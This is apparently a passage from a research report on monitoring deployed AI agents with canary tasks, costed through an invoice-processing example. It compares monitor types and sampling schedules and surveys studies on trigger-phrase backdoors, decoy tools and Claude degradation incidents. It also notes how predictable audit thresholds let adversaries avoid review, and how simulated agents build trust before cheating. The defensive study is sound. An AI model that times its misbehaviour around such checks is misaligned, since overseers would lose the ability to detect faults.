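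Restricting what an agent can do is an alternative to monitoring. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) accept that such restrictions matter but argue that they protect only against failures somebody can predict. Canaries have the same weakness, because somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. Their argument is less convincing for a simple payment limit, which caps the loss whatever caused the mistake.

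### What the same money buys elsewhere

Ten canaries cost the invoice company $5 a day. The table compares that with other ways of monitoring the same 200 invoices.

| Monitor | Daily cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten canary tasks | $5 | Faults that nobody has written a canary for |
| A clerk's review of two random invoices | $5 | Faults in unusual cases |
| A model judge that reads each finished invoice once | About $0.30 | Faults that the judge can't recognise |
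| A second model that scores each request | About $0.05 | Mistakes that both models make |
| An hourly check for a changed model | Less than $0.01 | Faults in the agent's memory or context |
| Fixed rules on every invoice | Close to zero once written | Anything the rules don't describe |

Random review can catch faults that nobody foresaw, provided the clerk recognises a mistake on seeing it. The table assumes that each review costs $2.50 in total. Two reviews a day would take 2.5 days on average to reveal a degraded agent, compared with half a day for ten canaries. Even so, including losses before detection, reviews alone cost about $22 a day at their best rate of four or five a day, compared with about $128 for canaries that miss 40% of degradations.

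The cheapest mix in this example is roughly three reviews and five canaries a day. It costs about $20 a day, only $2 less than reviews alone. Canaries save more when real work is hard to check. If a review costs $10, reviews alone cost about $45 a day and the best mix about $35. Canaries also help with rare cases such as changed bank details. If one invoice in 200 has changed bank details, three random reviews a day would include one only about every 67 days.

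Estimates of the cost of a model judge vary widely. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* says that judging every step costs more than running the agent. But Li puts the cost of one judgement by a strong model reading about 600 tokens at $0.00156. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) estimates $288 for 211,386 judgements, or about $0.0014 each, using cheaper models that read about 7,600 tokens on average.

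The difference comes mostly from how much the judge reads and how often. *MCAIR* (2026) measured an average of about 1,160 tokens when a judge saw only an agent's final answer and 4,960 when it saw the full record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds up the tokens the judge reads and writes at every check, so more frequent checks raise the total. If a record has ten messages of 500 tokens each, reading it once takes 5,000 tokens, while rereading everything so far after each message takes 27,500.

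A judge costs $0.30 a day to run, but investigating its false flags can cost much more. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* measured a judge that caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs. At those rates, a healthy invoice agent would produce about 12 flags a day, and investigating them at $10 each would cost $120. The company could instead monitor the daily total of flags, which would rise to about 30 when the agent degraded. If the judge's errors were independent, an alarm set at 24 flags would go off on about nine days in ten with a degraded agent and less than once a year with a healthy one.

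That makes a judge faster and cheaper than ten canaries for this fault, but it would do badly on others. The judge in the experiment caught all 21 cases where an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the experimenters had corrupted the agent's context. If the invoice agent's context were corrupted, its daily flags would rise only from 12 to about 16, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. These rates come from 161 prompts and a single judge, so they may not hold for invoices.

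The judge can also change, since it is usually a model that another company runs. To detect this, Li regularly gives the judge a fixed set of items that people have already graded. These items serve as canary tasks for the judge. This check detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, testing recent results for a difference after each new result, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

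A company with heavy traffic can save money by monitoring in two stages. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its policy-violation filters from 23% to about 1% by checking everything lightly and running a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

A second model that scores each request is cheaper still, because it never reads the agent's work. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested this with filters that decide whether a request is harmful. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 each scored the same 200 requests, and a large disagreement counted as an alarm. This cost $0.24 per 1,000 requests, including $0.223 for the second model, GPT-4.1. Only one of the 50 harmful requests and none of the 150 harmless ones caused an alarm. The other 49 harmful requests didn't because both models recognised them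 as harmful.

Checking one model against another reveals only mistakes that one makes and the other doesn't. This method did much better against attacks designed to fool one particular filter, where a second filter exposed 37 of the 49 requests that had got past the first. For the invoice agent, a second model that read the same misleading notes might well make the same mistake.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also shows that monitors that use little compute can fail without anyone noticing. Three reasoning models, limited to 16 tokens per reply, used them all before answering and returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. The experiment's software hid the problem by filling in a default score. Another monitor, which watched for changes in the distribution of scores, gave false alarms on 4% of harmless streams in its original test but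 on 23% when the traffic came from several kinds of source. Recalibrating it on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to under 3%.

The same research included a test that resembles canary tasks, with secret factual questions placed in 1,950 sessions. The grading program passed any reply that wasn't empty or a refusal, without checking it against the known answer, so fake answers passed in all 150 GPT-5.1 sessions that used them.

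The cheapest monitors detect only whether the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the model a single letter and compare the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. At one request an hour, this method costs $0.14 a year, and it distinguished changed from unchanged models slightly better than the algebra questions that cost $332. However, only 23% of the models they checked on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that hourly checks with five specially chosen prompts would cost $0.52 a year. Neither method can show whether a change made the agent worse at invoices.

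When software can work out the right answer from the records, fixed rules often offer the best trade-off between resources used and failures caught. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested a program that recalculated each agent's total from its tool results and checked that the agent had made every required tool call. The program caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs. On a later set of tasks, it caught 93% and raised no false alarms in 64 sound runs. The tasks were simple enough for a program to recalculate the answers, so the results don't extend to work that needs judgement.

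A simple program could also do much of the Brandt canary's job. Before any real payment, it can check that the bank account matches the supplier record and block the payment if it doesn't. It would check all 200 invoices, not just a sample, and would work whether or not the agent had degraded. The company's canaries are then more useful on tasks that no such rule can check, such as deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a price increase is good enough to approve the invoice.

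## When should an agent's canary rate rise, by how much, and when should it fall?

A company with one agent can choose a canary rate from that agent's own costs, but a company with a hundred agents may have a limited supply of canaries and have to decide which agents get them. Giving more of a fixed supply to the riskier agents helps only a little. A score that correctly picks out agents with four times the usual hazard reduces losses by just 10%. Raising an agent's rate just after it fails a canary is often more useful, and factories have long used this method in quality control.

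### Sharing canaries across a fleet

Suppose 100 agents share 100 canaries a day, and a risk score flags 20 of them. The flagged agents have four times the hazard of the others. Each agent's expected loss before detection is proportional to its hazard divided by its canary rate, so the loss for the whole fleet is proportional to

Σ hᵢ / nᵢ

The table sets the hazard of an unflagged agent to 1. Its last column shows the results if the flags carry no information and every agent has the average hazard, 1.6.

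| How the company divides the canaries | Canaries a day, unflagged | Canaries a day, flagged | Relative loss | Relative loss if the flags mean nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| In proportion to the square root of the hazard | 0.83 | 1.67 | 144 | 173 |
| In proportion to the hazard | 0.63 | 2.5 | 160 | 218 |

Dividing the canaries in proportion to hazard is no better than ignoring the risk score and giving every agent an equal share. If a degraded agent fails 20% of canaries, it takes five days on average to fail one under equal shares. Proportional shares reduce this to two days for the 20 flagged agents but raise it to eight for the other 80, and the two effects cancel out. Shares proportional to the square root of hazard give three days for the flagged agents and six for the others.

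The square root follows from the benefit of adding one canary, which reduces an agent's loss by about h/n². Under equal shares, an extra canary would therefore reduce loss four times as much on a flagged agent as on an unflagged one, and under proportional shares the reverse is true. Total loss is lowest when h/n² is the same for every agent, which makes n proportional to √h. The same reasoning applies to the amount at stake, so an agent whose mistakes do 100 times as much damage should get ten times as many canaries.

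By the same formula, giving flagged agents g times the rate of the others beats equal shares only if their hazard is more than g times as high, whatever share of the fleet is flagged. Doubling the rate therefore helps only if flagged agents are more than twice as likely to degrade. Few warning signs are known to be that strong. In Jiang and Colditz's cohort, for example, opening an unneeded file was associated with about twice the odds of probing. If a sign like this doubled the hazard of 20 agents, the best rate for them would be 1.4 times that of the others, and the loss would fall by only about 2%.

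Flags help much more when they pick out a few very risky agents. If five agents have 25 times the hazard of the other 95, switching from equal shares to square-root shares cuts the loss by 35%, from 220 to 144. Each of the five agents then gets about 4.2 canaries a day, and each of the others gets about 0.83.

The company can also add canaries for flagged agents without taking any from the rest. In the original fleet, raising the 20 flagged agents from one canary a day to two takes 20 more canaries and reduces the loss from 160 to 120. Spreading the same 20 canaries over all the agents would reduce it to 133. Even if the flags mean nothing, the extra canaries reduce the loss from 160 to 144, so a bad score wastes some canaries but does no other damage. Larger increases lose the advantage over an even spread. Giving each flagged agent four a day takes 60 more canaries and reduces the loss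 to 100, the same as spreading those 60 over all the agents.

For the invoice company, the total number of canaries matters far more than how it divides them among agents. At a hazard of 1% for unflagged agents, dividing 100 canaries equally costs $50 a day and leaves expected losses of $8,000. Giving every agent 13 canaries a day would cut the total cost to about $1,265. The best plan with flags, which gives unflagged agents 10 a day and flagged agents 20, has a total cost of $1,200. A risk score therefore matters most when something other than money limits the number of canaries, such as canary writers' time or the capacity of the stand-in systems.

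### Designing the threshold rule

The simplest rule raises an agent's canary rate when its risk score passes a threshold. The decaying score described earlier normally settles at 10 and jumps by 20 when a clerk corrects the agent. With a threshold of 25, one correction takes the score to 30 and triggers the elevated rate. Two days later the score is 22.8, below the threshold, and the rate falls again.

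Under this rule, the canary rate of an agent that needs a correction every week would rise and fall every week. *X̄* charts, which plot the average of each sample from a production line, have the same problem when the time between samples varies. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* describes frequent switching as a practical complication and proposes rules based on runs of samples that considerably reduce it. A lower threshold for returning to the normal rate has a similar effect. If the rate rises when the score reaches 25 and falls only when the score drops to 15, a single correction keeps the rate up for a week, and an agent corrected every week stays at the higher rate because its score never falls below about 16.

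When the rate should fall depends on why it rose.

| Why the score rose | What the company does | When the rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the agent for a month | Runs one batch of canaries | After about 18 passes in a row |
| A clerk corrected the agent | Uses the elevated rate | When the score decays to the return threshold |
| The agent's memory has filled up | Uses the elevated rate | When somebody clears the memory |
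| The agent now handles larger invoices | Uses the elevated rate, with canaries that resemble the large invoices | When it goes back to small ones |
| The agent failed a canary | Runs more canaries at once | After about 12 passes, which offset the failure |

No agent's rate should fall to zero, however good its record. The score may be wrong, and Zhao and Lo's simulated cheaters earned good reputations before they started sending false results. A minimum of one canary every two days would reveal a degraded invoice agent in ten days on average. Delegation Risk Framework also suggests an audit whenever 24 hours have passed since the last one. Applying that rule strictly to canaries would use up the whole supply of 100 a day, leaving none to move to riskier agents.

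A fixed threshold can also help an attacker. *Queue & AI* (2026), an analysis of how people review AI output, points out that adversaries who learn which cases get little review can concentrate their attacks just below the threshold. Random timing makes this harder. *Delegation Risk Framework* recommends combining several sources of randomness and giving the agent the same response whether or not an audit is coming. Random timing adds only about half the average gap between canaries to the mean detection delay, or a little over an hour at ten canaries a day.

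Spreading canaries thinly makes it hard to judge any single agent. A CUSUM chart needs about 13 canaries on average to detect a degraded invoice agent. Under the square-root split, running that many takes 16 days for an unflagged agent and eight for a flagged one. Combining all the results doesn't help if only one agent has degraded, because the fleet's expected failures rise only from 2.0 to 2.2 a day. But if a model update degrades all 100 agents, failures rise from about 2 a day to about 20, and the company can notice within a day.

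*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that spreading canaries over many agents can leave too few per agent for a significance test, which would hide one agent's decline. The paper's catalogue of threats was drafted with generative AI and does not measure this one, but the arithmetic above supports the warning. An operator can respond by keeping the ordinary rate low and running many more canaries on an agent as soon as it fails one.

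### Letting the results set the rate

Quality engineers developed this approach in the 1980s for production lines. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988) proposed waiting a short time before the next sample if the last one shows some sign of a change, and a long time if it shows none. A 1987 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Variable sampling interval control charts*, had studied the same change to standard practice.

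A fair comparison of a variable schedule with a fixed one should give both the same average number of samples. *Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022) holds the average sampling interval and the time between false alarms constant, then looks for the design that detects a change soonest.

The company gives the invoice agent two canaries a day. When the agent fails one, the company immediately runs ten more and raises an alarm if at least two of those fail. A degraded agent fails one canary in five, and each failure on an ordinary canary has a 62% chance of leading to an alarm. Detection therefore takes about eight ordinary canaries, or four days. A healthy agent fails only one in 50, with a 1.6% chance that the extra canaries then trigger the alarm, so it causes a false alarm about once every four years.

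The follow-ups bring a healthy agent's average to 2.4 canaries a day. At a steady 2.4 a day, the CUSUM chart described earlier would take 5.4 days to detect the degraded agent and would give a false alarm about every ten months. The variable schedule detects the degraded agent sooner and gives fewer false alarms. Its advantage shrinks if the ten follow-ups tend to pass or fail together, as they may on copies of one snapshot, so the company should use several types of canary.

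Research on control charts generally favours variable schedules. *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* (Amin and Miller, 1993) reports that theoretical studies had found them more efficient for all but very large changes. This exception makes sense for canaries too, because if a degraded agent fails every canary, the first one reveals the problem and most of the delay is the wait for it.

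Most of this work uses continuous measurements, whereas canary results are passes and failures. *Variable sampling intervals for control charts using count data* (1988) is closer to the canary case because it extends the method to counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare events in a period. *Variable sampling in multiparameter Shewhart charts* is relevant to a company with several types of canary. It found variable intervals substantially more efficient than fixed ones for monitoring several quantities at once, both with a separate chart for each quantity and with one combined statistic.

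One drawback is that nobody can predict the sampling times beyond the next sample. *Control charts applying a sequential test at fixed sampling intervals* (1993) describes a chart that avoids this by sampling at fixed times and running a sequential test at each. The invoice company could do the same every Monday, running canaries until Wald's test reached a decision. A predictable time is convenient for staff but makes the canaries easier to anticipate.

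This research supports raising the rate after a failed canary. It doesn't show that raising the rate because an agent's memory is full would help, since the schedule in all these charts depends on the results of the samples themselves.

### Adaptive checks on language model agents

The closest test on language model agents is *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which schedules inspections of coding agents. At each inspection, a second language model, the monitor, reads the agent's recent steps. If the agent is broadly on track, the monitor adds advice and lets it continue. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the next step and has the agent try again.

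Inspections start five steps apart. Each one that ends in advice lengthens the gap by two steps, up to 20, and each discarded step resets it to five. The test used 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the agent fixed 42.3% of the bugs, compared with 17.0% without a monitor and 34.0% with the best of three simpler monitors that inspected at fixed intervals.

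Most of that improvement didn't come from the schedule. Wang and colleagues also ran Cadence's two types of intervention at fixed intervals.

| Schedule, with the same interventions | Bugs fixed | Inspections per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |

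The adaptive schedule fixed about as many bugs as a fixed gap of five steps, with 27% fewer inspections. It scored nine percentage points higher than a fixed gap of seven while using a similar number of tokens. Inspecting every three steps gave the highest score, but its lead over the adaptive schedule wasn't statistically significant, so the schedule mainly saved inspections. It was also sensitive to its settings. Lengthening the gap by six steps each time instead of two reduced the share of bugs fixed to 34.0%.

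An earlier experiment in the same work shows where frequent checks help. The researchers divided the 300 bugs into 145 that an unmonitored GPT-5-mini agent had fixed and 155 that it had not. Of the 155, the agent fixed 23.9% with inspections every three steps and 14.2% with inspections every 15 steps. Of the 145, it fixed at least 88% at every interval tested. But the researchers formed these groups after seeing the outcomes, which an operator can't do. A live risk score would sort agents less accurately, so using it to target checks would help less.

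Cadence's inspections repair the work as well as examine it, whereas a canary only produces a result. Cadence's scheduling rule is still easy to adapt. After a failure, the company could run a canary every 20 invoices and lengthen the gap by 7 invoices after each pass. After 12 passes, which would take about three and a half days, the gap would be back to 100 invoices, or two canaries a day. It takes about the same number of passes to offset the failure.

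Delegation Risk Framework proposes auditing critical work ten times as often as low-risk work. If the aim is to detect lasting degradation, this tenfold difference beats a uniform rate only when critical work carries more than ten times the risk of low-risk work, and is optimal only when critical work carries 100 times the risk. The framework doesn't include an estimate of how much riskier critical work is. It is also inconsistent about the base rate, since another of its tables puts random deep audits at 2% of tasks.

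### What to do after a failed canary

A single failure is weak evidence of degradation, so the company should first run more canaries. It should decide in advance how many failures will count as confirmation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends this for canary releases and adds that the risk tier should determine who can roll a change back. With a sequential test, the company can check the follow-up canaries one by one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes such a test at Netflix, which lets software stop a bad release automatically while strictly limiting false alarms.

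Meanwhile, the company can limit what the agent can do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises organisations to control an agent's actions rather than its thinking, for instance by requiring human approval before it transfers money. It also warns that overly tight controls lose the benefit of having an agent. A short hold keeps most of that benefit. If ten follow-ups take an hour of an eight-hour day, about 25 invoices wait for approval. A degraded agent costs the company about $125 an hour, so at the 9% chance of degradation after one failure, the hold prevents an expected loss of about $11. If nobody responds in time, the software should reject the payment, since Nguyen and colleagues describe how attackers could exploit systems that approve requests automatically after a delay.

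### Does a restart help?

Stopping a degraded agent limits the damage, but restarting it helps only if the new attempt is likely to go better. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive the change in an agent's success rate when each alarm triggers a restart:

G = (1 − q)·τ·p − q·φ·(1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining time and budget. The monitor catches a share τ of the attempts that would fail and wrongly flags a share φ of those that would succeed. The first term is the gain from restarting attempts that would have failed, and the second is the loss from interrupting attempts that would have succeeded.

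With q = 50%, τ = 90% and φ = 10%, the monitor is right 90% of the time. Restarting whenever it raises an alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt can't succeed, but raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The monitor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use accuracy alone to decide whether to restart.

Jain and Vedam also studied 194 runs of coding agents on 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. In the first experiment, two models each made five attempts at seven issues, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records, the researchers estimated the effect of restarting after 16 calls and using the other 14 for a new attempt.

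The restart rule raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one unsuccessful attempt at one issue. The rule reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its solutions arrived after call 16. On 12 further issues with GPT-5.6 Luna, the rule brought no gain, and over all 19 issues it was 0.2 points worse than not restarting.

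They then asked whether the records could justify a choice between restarting and continuing on any particular issue. They made 103 comparisons, each for one model and one issue at one of six points during the attempt. A strict statistical test settled none of them, largely because there were only five attempts per model and issue. That test would require 90 failures in a row to show that the chance of success was below 10%, so an operator with a handful of past restarts can't be sure that restarting works.

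Clearing the context while keeping the files did no better. On four hard issues, the researchers cleared an agent's conversation whenever it made three invalid tool calls in a row. None of the 20 treated attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 untreated attempts, and the average cost was 56.7% higher. The treated attempts no longer ended with the invalid-call error, so tracking only that error would have made the treatment look very effective.

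These were single coding tasks without months of agent history, and the restarts followed fixed rules rather than failed canaries. The formula still applies to the invoice agent. A reset erases useful notes along with misleading ones, so the company should first compare a fresh session with a snapshot copy, as described earlier, to check whether the memory is causing the fault.

The response can also depend on how serious the problem is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent fixed 42.3% of the bugs when Cadence chose between giving advice and discarding a step according to severity. The agent fixed 35.0% when Cadence gave advice at every inspection and 38.0% when it discarded a step every time.

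### Rechecking earlier work

Once follow-up canaries confirm that an agent has degraded, some of its recent work is probably wrong. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021) describes a simpler version of this problem. MongoDB's engineers used canary tests to check the machines on which they measured their software's speed. When a canary result was abnormal, their system suppressed the task's other results and scheduled the task again. Some machine problems lasted for a while, so an immediate rerun could be affected too.

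The invoice company can't discard payments, so it has to decide how far back to review them. The last passed canary is a poor place to stop, because a degraded agent still passes 80% of canaries. If an agent fails a canary after a long run of passes and turns out to be degraded, there is only about an 18% chance that the degradation began after the last pass. To have a 95% chance of reaching the point where it began, the company has to go back about 15 canaries. That means reviewing 300 invoices at ten canaries a day, or 1,500 at two a day. At $2.50 per review, the higher rate saves $3,000 each time an agent degrades, a benefit that the one-agent cost model leaves out.

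A clerk can often stop sooner by starting with the latest invoices and working backwards. A block of 50 contains about ten mistakes if the agent was already degraded and about one if it was healthy. The clerk can therefore stop at the first block with few mistakes, unless the fault comes and goes.

### Returning an agent to work

An agent taken out of service produces no new results, so nobody can tell whether it has recovered. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a network of agents that review one another's work. Each agent is in one of three states. A normal agent works without restriction. A watched agent keeps working, but two other agents review everything it produces. An isolated agent gets no ordinary tasks.

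The system compares each agent's review scores with those of normal neighbours doing similar work, and measures how far the agent falls short, relative to the usual variation between them. It changes nothing until it has at least three comparable results. An agent becomes watched at a shortfall of 1.2, and isolated after two updates in a row at 2 or above. After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a probe, which is a real task whose result two agents review. The isolated agent becomes watched again when its shortfall drops below 2, and normal only after a later result below 1.2.

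Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on 630 maths problems with six agents, two of which degraded and later recovered. Over five repetitions, the system took on average 8.0 tasks to isolate one degraded agent and 12.4 to isolate the other. It kept both isolated, except for probes, until they had recovered, and then took 46.0 and 45.0 tasks to return them to normal work. The return is slow partly because an isolated agent gets at most one probe every ten tasks and the system averages its latest eight shortfalls.

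In another test, the researchers compared ways of detecting degradation, using two pairs of models and six agents with each. A CUSUM rule wrongly isolated two of four healthy agents with one pair and missed one of two degraded agents with the other. The comparison with neighbours made neither mistake. CUSUM is easier to use with canaries, because the operator can measure the healthy failure rate in advance instead of relying on scores from other models. Comparing neighbours also can't reveal a decline that affects all of them equally.

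The detection delays are probably optimistic for real agents. In the main experiments, the researchers simulated degradation by replacing a 120-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one. In an audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. An invoice agent whose failure rate rises from 2% to 20% would be much harder to detect. Its operator could still copy the gradual return. Canaries would work well as the probes because they test an isolated agent without giving it real payments.

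### Testing the human reviewers

All of these steps rely on people to investigate alarms and recheck invoices, and people make mistakes too. If a clerk wrongly dismisses a quarter of genuine alarms, and each alarm is an independent chance to catch the problem, the mean detection delay rises by a third. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls for AI companies to measure how reliably they, including their human reviewers, catch problems in agents' work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, has planted failures in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

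The invoice company could run such a test by planting known mistakes among the invoices a clerk rechecks and blocking payment on the affected invoices. If the clerk finds 30 of 40 planted mistakes, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 87%. As with error seeding in software, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

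Tests on AI reviewers suggest which mistakes to include in canaries. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI models and review tools. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding something false. An agent that holds an invoice but forgets to tell anyone makes a similar mistake, so canaries should include omissions. Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged sound passages, and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

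Reusing the same planted mistakes can also make a reviewer look better than it is. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) repeatedly tested an automated quality check on a set of items with known faults. The check caught all the obvious ones from the start, but at first it caught only 33% of those that were out of date or from unreliable sources, and 67% of those that mixed real data with false conclusions. After 163 rounds, it caught them all. Its developers had added checks along the way, so the perfect score doesn't show how well it would catch new faults.

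Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers from becoming careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 draft reports with planted errors and a tool for looking up the correct figures. When told that the error rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When told 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it was told the truth. The experiment didn't test people, but clerks who almost never find a mistake may also stop looking. In 100 invoices from a healthy agent, a clerk would find about two mistakes. Adding five invoices with planted mistakes would raise the rate from 2% to nearly 7%.

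## What have tests on models and live services shown?

There appears to be no published test of canary injection as a whole, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts. Two experiments put probes into a model's ordinary work, and researchers have used fixed prompts to detect changes in models that other companies run. Anthropic has also described six faults that made its Claude models or products worse. The tests show that repeated probes can reveal some changes, sometimes for less than a dollar a year. None of them measured whether probes reduce the number of real tasks that go wrong.

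### Decoy tools

The larger of the two experiments, by Anand and Chattaraj, tested canary tools, which are decoys rather than known-answer tasks. It indirectly tested one assumption behind canary tasks, that an agent's response to a planted probe reveals something about its other work.

The researchers gave agents 12 working tools, for jobs such as converting units and searching the web, and made six decoys from each. The last two columns of this table show how often models called each type of decoy at least once in a task that contained it.

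| Decoy | What is wrong with it | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | It advertises powers the task doesn't need. | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that its description leaves out. | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | It covers one special case, such as the weather in a single city. | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | It returns old, stored data. | 2.1% | 14.4% |
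| Temporal decoy | It carries an outdated date or version. | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | It requires an input the agent can't supply. | 0.8% | 24.5% |

Eight models attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: without decoys, with decoys chosen to suit the task, and with all six types of decoy at once. Each model repeated each task three times per condition, for a total of 8,640 runs. A ninth model judged whether the agent had completed the task, and its verdict matched a researcher's on 38 of 40 runs.

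With the chosen decoys, the average share of tool calls that went to a decoy ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Runs with more decoy calls failed more often. The rank correlation between decoy calls and success was −0.34 (95% interval −0.40 to −0.28), where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

This correlation is weaker support for canary tasks than it seems. It pools eight very different models, and ranking the models themselves on the two measures gives a correlation of about −0.85. Much of the relationship could therefore come from weak models doing badly on both measures, but an operator wants to know whether one particular agent has become worse. Calling a decoy can also cause the failure directly, by wasting a step or returning old data. A canary run on a snapshot copy doesn't affect real work in this way, so its result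 may be less closely related to real failures.

There are also large exceptions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed 61% of the tasks, but GPT-4.1 sent 31% of its calls to decoys, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 5%.

The differences between decoys are more useful for designing canaries. Suppose a provider quietly replaced a typical hosted model with Llama 3.1 8B. The capability mirage would catch the new model about as often as the old one, so it would barely help detect the switch. The parameter trap would catch the new model 24.5% of the time, up from 0.8% for the old one, so a failure would be about 30 times as likely after the switch. A canary that a healthy agent almost never fails can therefore be more informative than one it often fails. Anand and Chattaraj compared different models, not one service before and after a switch, so these figures only illustrate the point.

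When the researchers put all six types of decoy into every task, the share of calls going to decoys fell for five of the six hosted models. GPT-5.2's share fell from 17.8% to 11.8%, while only Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, from 4.9% to 7.7%. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that capable models read tool descriptions more carefully when more options compete. The share for Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 29% to 72% because it got stuck calling decoys repeatedly.

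This result shows that adding probes can change the behaviour they are meant to measure, but it doesn't test a higher canary rate, because the extra decoys were all in the same task. An operator who runs canaries in the live session and measures the healthy failure rate at two canaries a day should measure it again at ten a day.

The decoys also lowered task completion rates for some models. Compared with using no decoys, GPT-5.2's rate fell by 11 percentage points with the chosen decoys, and Qwen3-8B's fell by 48 points with all six types. The two Claude models showed no significant drop. Anand and Chattaraj use the phrase "canary injection" for adding decoys before deployment as a check that uses few resources. Lower completion rates matter less at that stage.

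Many agents recovered from their mistakes. In 1,313 runs, the agent called at least one decoy. It still completed the task in 52% of the runs where it later switched to a correct tool, compared with 16% of those where it didn't. Grading only the final result would therefore miss the decoy call in about half of the runs where the agent switched.

### Simple questions with known answers

In their backdoor experiment, Zanbaghi and colleagues used five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis. For each prompt they collected four replies with the trigger phrase and four without, for a total of 20 triggered and 20 safe replies.

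Researchers stored four safe answers to each of the ten canary questions. They then measured how close in meaning the two answers in each new reply were to the nearest stored ones. A perfect match scored 1, and a score below 0.94 raised the alarm. The average score was 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it.

| Check | Triggered replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canary questions | 75% | 0% |
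| Comparison of the reply's meaning with earlier safe replies | 70% | 0% |
| Either check | 85% | 0% |

With 20 replies of each kind, the true detection rate of the canary questions could be from about 51% to 91%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 17%. On 200 invoices a day, 17% would mean 34 false alarms. The real uncertainty is larger because four replies to the same prompt aren't independent. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds to get the best score and describe no separate test set, which tends to make results look better than they are. They list 20 detected and 3 missed backdoor replies, although there were only 20 in total, so they probably swapped two of the numbers.

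The result depended on putting the canary questions in the same prompts as the trigger, because the backdoor was active only in those prompts. In a separate session, the backdoor would have stayed inactive and the answers would have looked normal. This supports testing an agent in the context where it works, but even a test on a snapshot copy would miss a trigger that arrives later in a real invoice.

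Questions such as "What is 2+2?" can reveal a fault that disrupts nearly every reply, like this backdoor. But they need no tools, files or memory, so they represent very little of an agent's work. An invoice agent could answer all ten correctly and still pay the wrong account. The questions also wouldn't have tested whether models could keep track of events they had to add up, which they failed to do in Şenol's long conversations. The check measures similarity of meaning instead of correctness, so a right answer in unfamiliar wording might set off the alarm.

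### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's own accounts are the best evidence here about unplanned degradation. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models, and the 2026 account covers changes to Claude Code and related products.

| Fault | Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to mid-September 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. |
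| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Models occasionally produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply. |
| Compiler bug | Late August to September 12, 2025 | The software that selects the next token sometimes dropped the most likely one. |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code reasoned less by default. |
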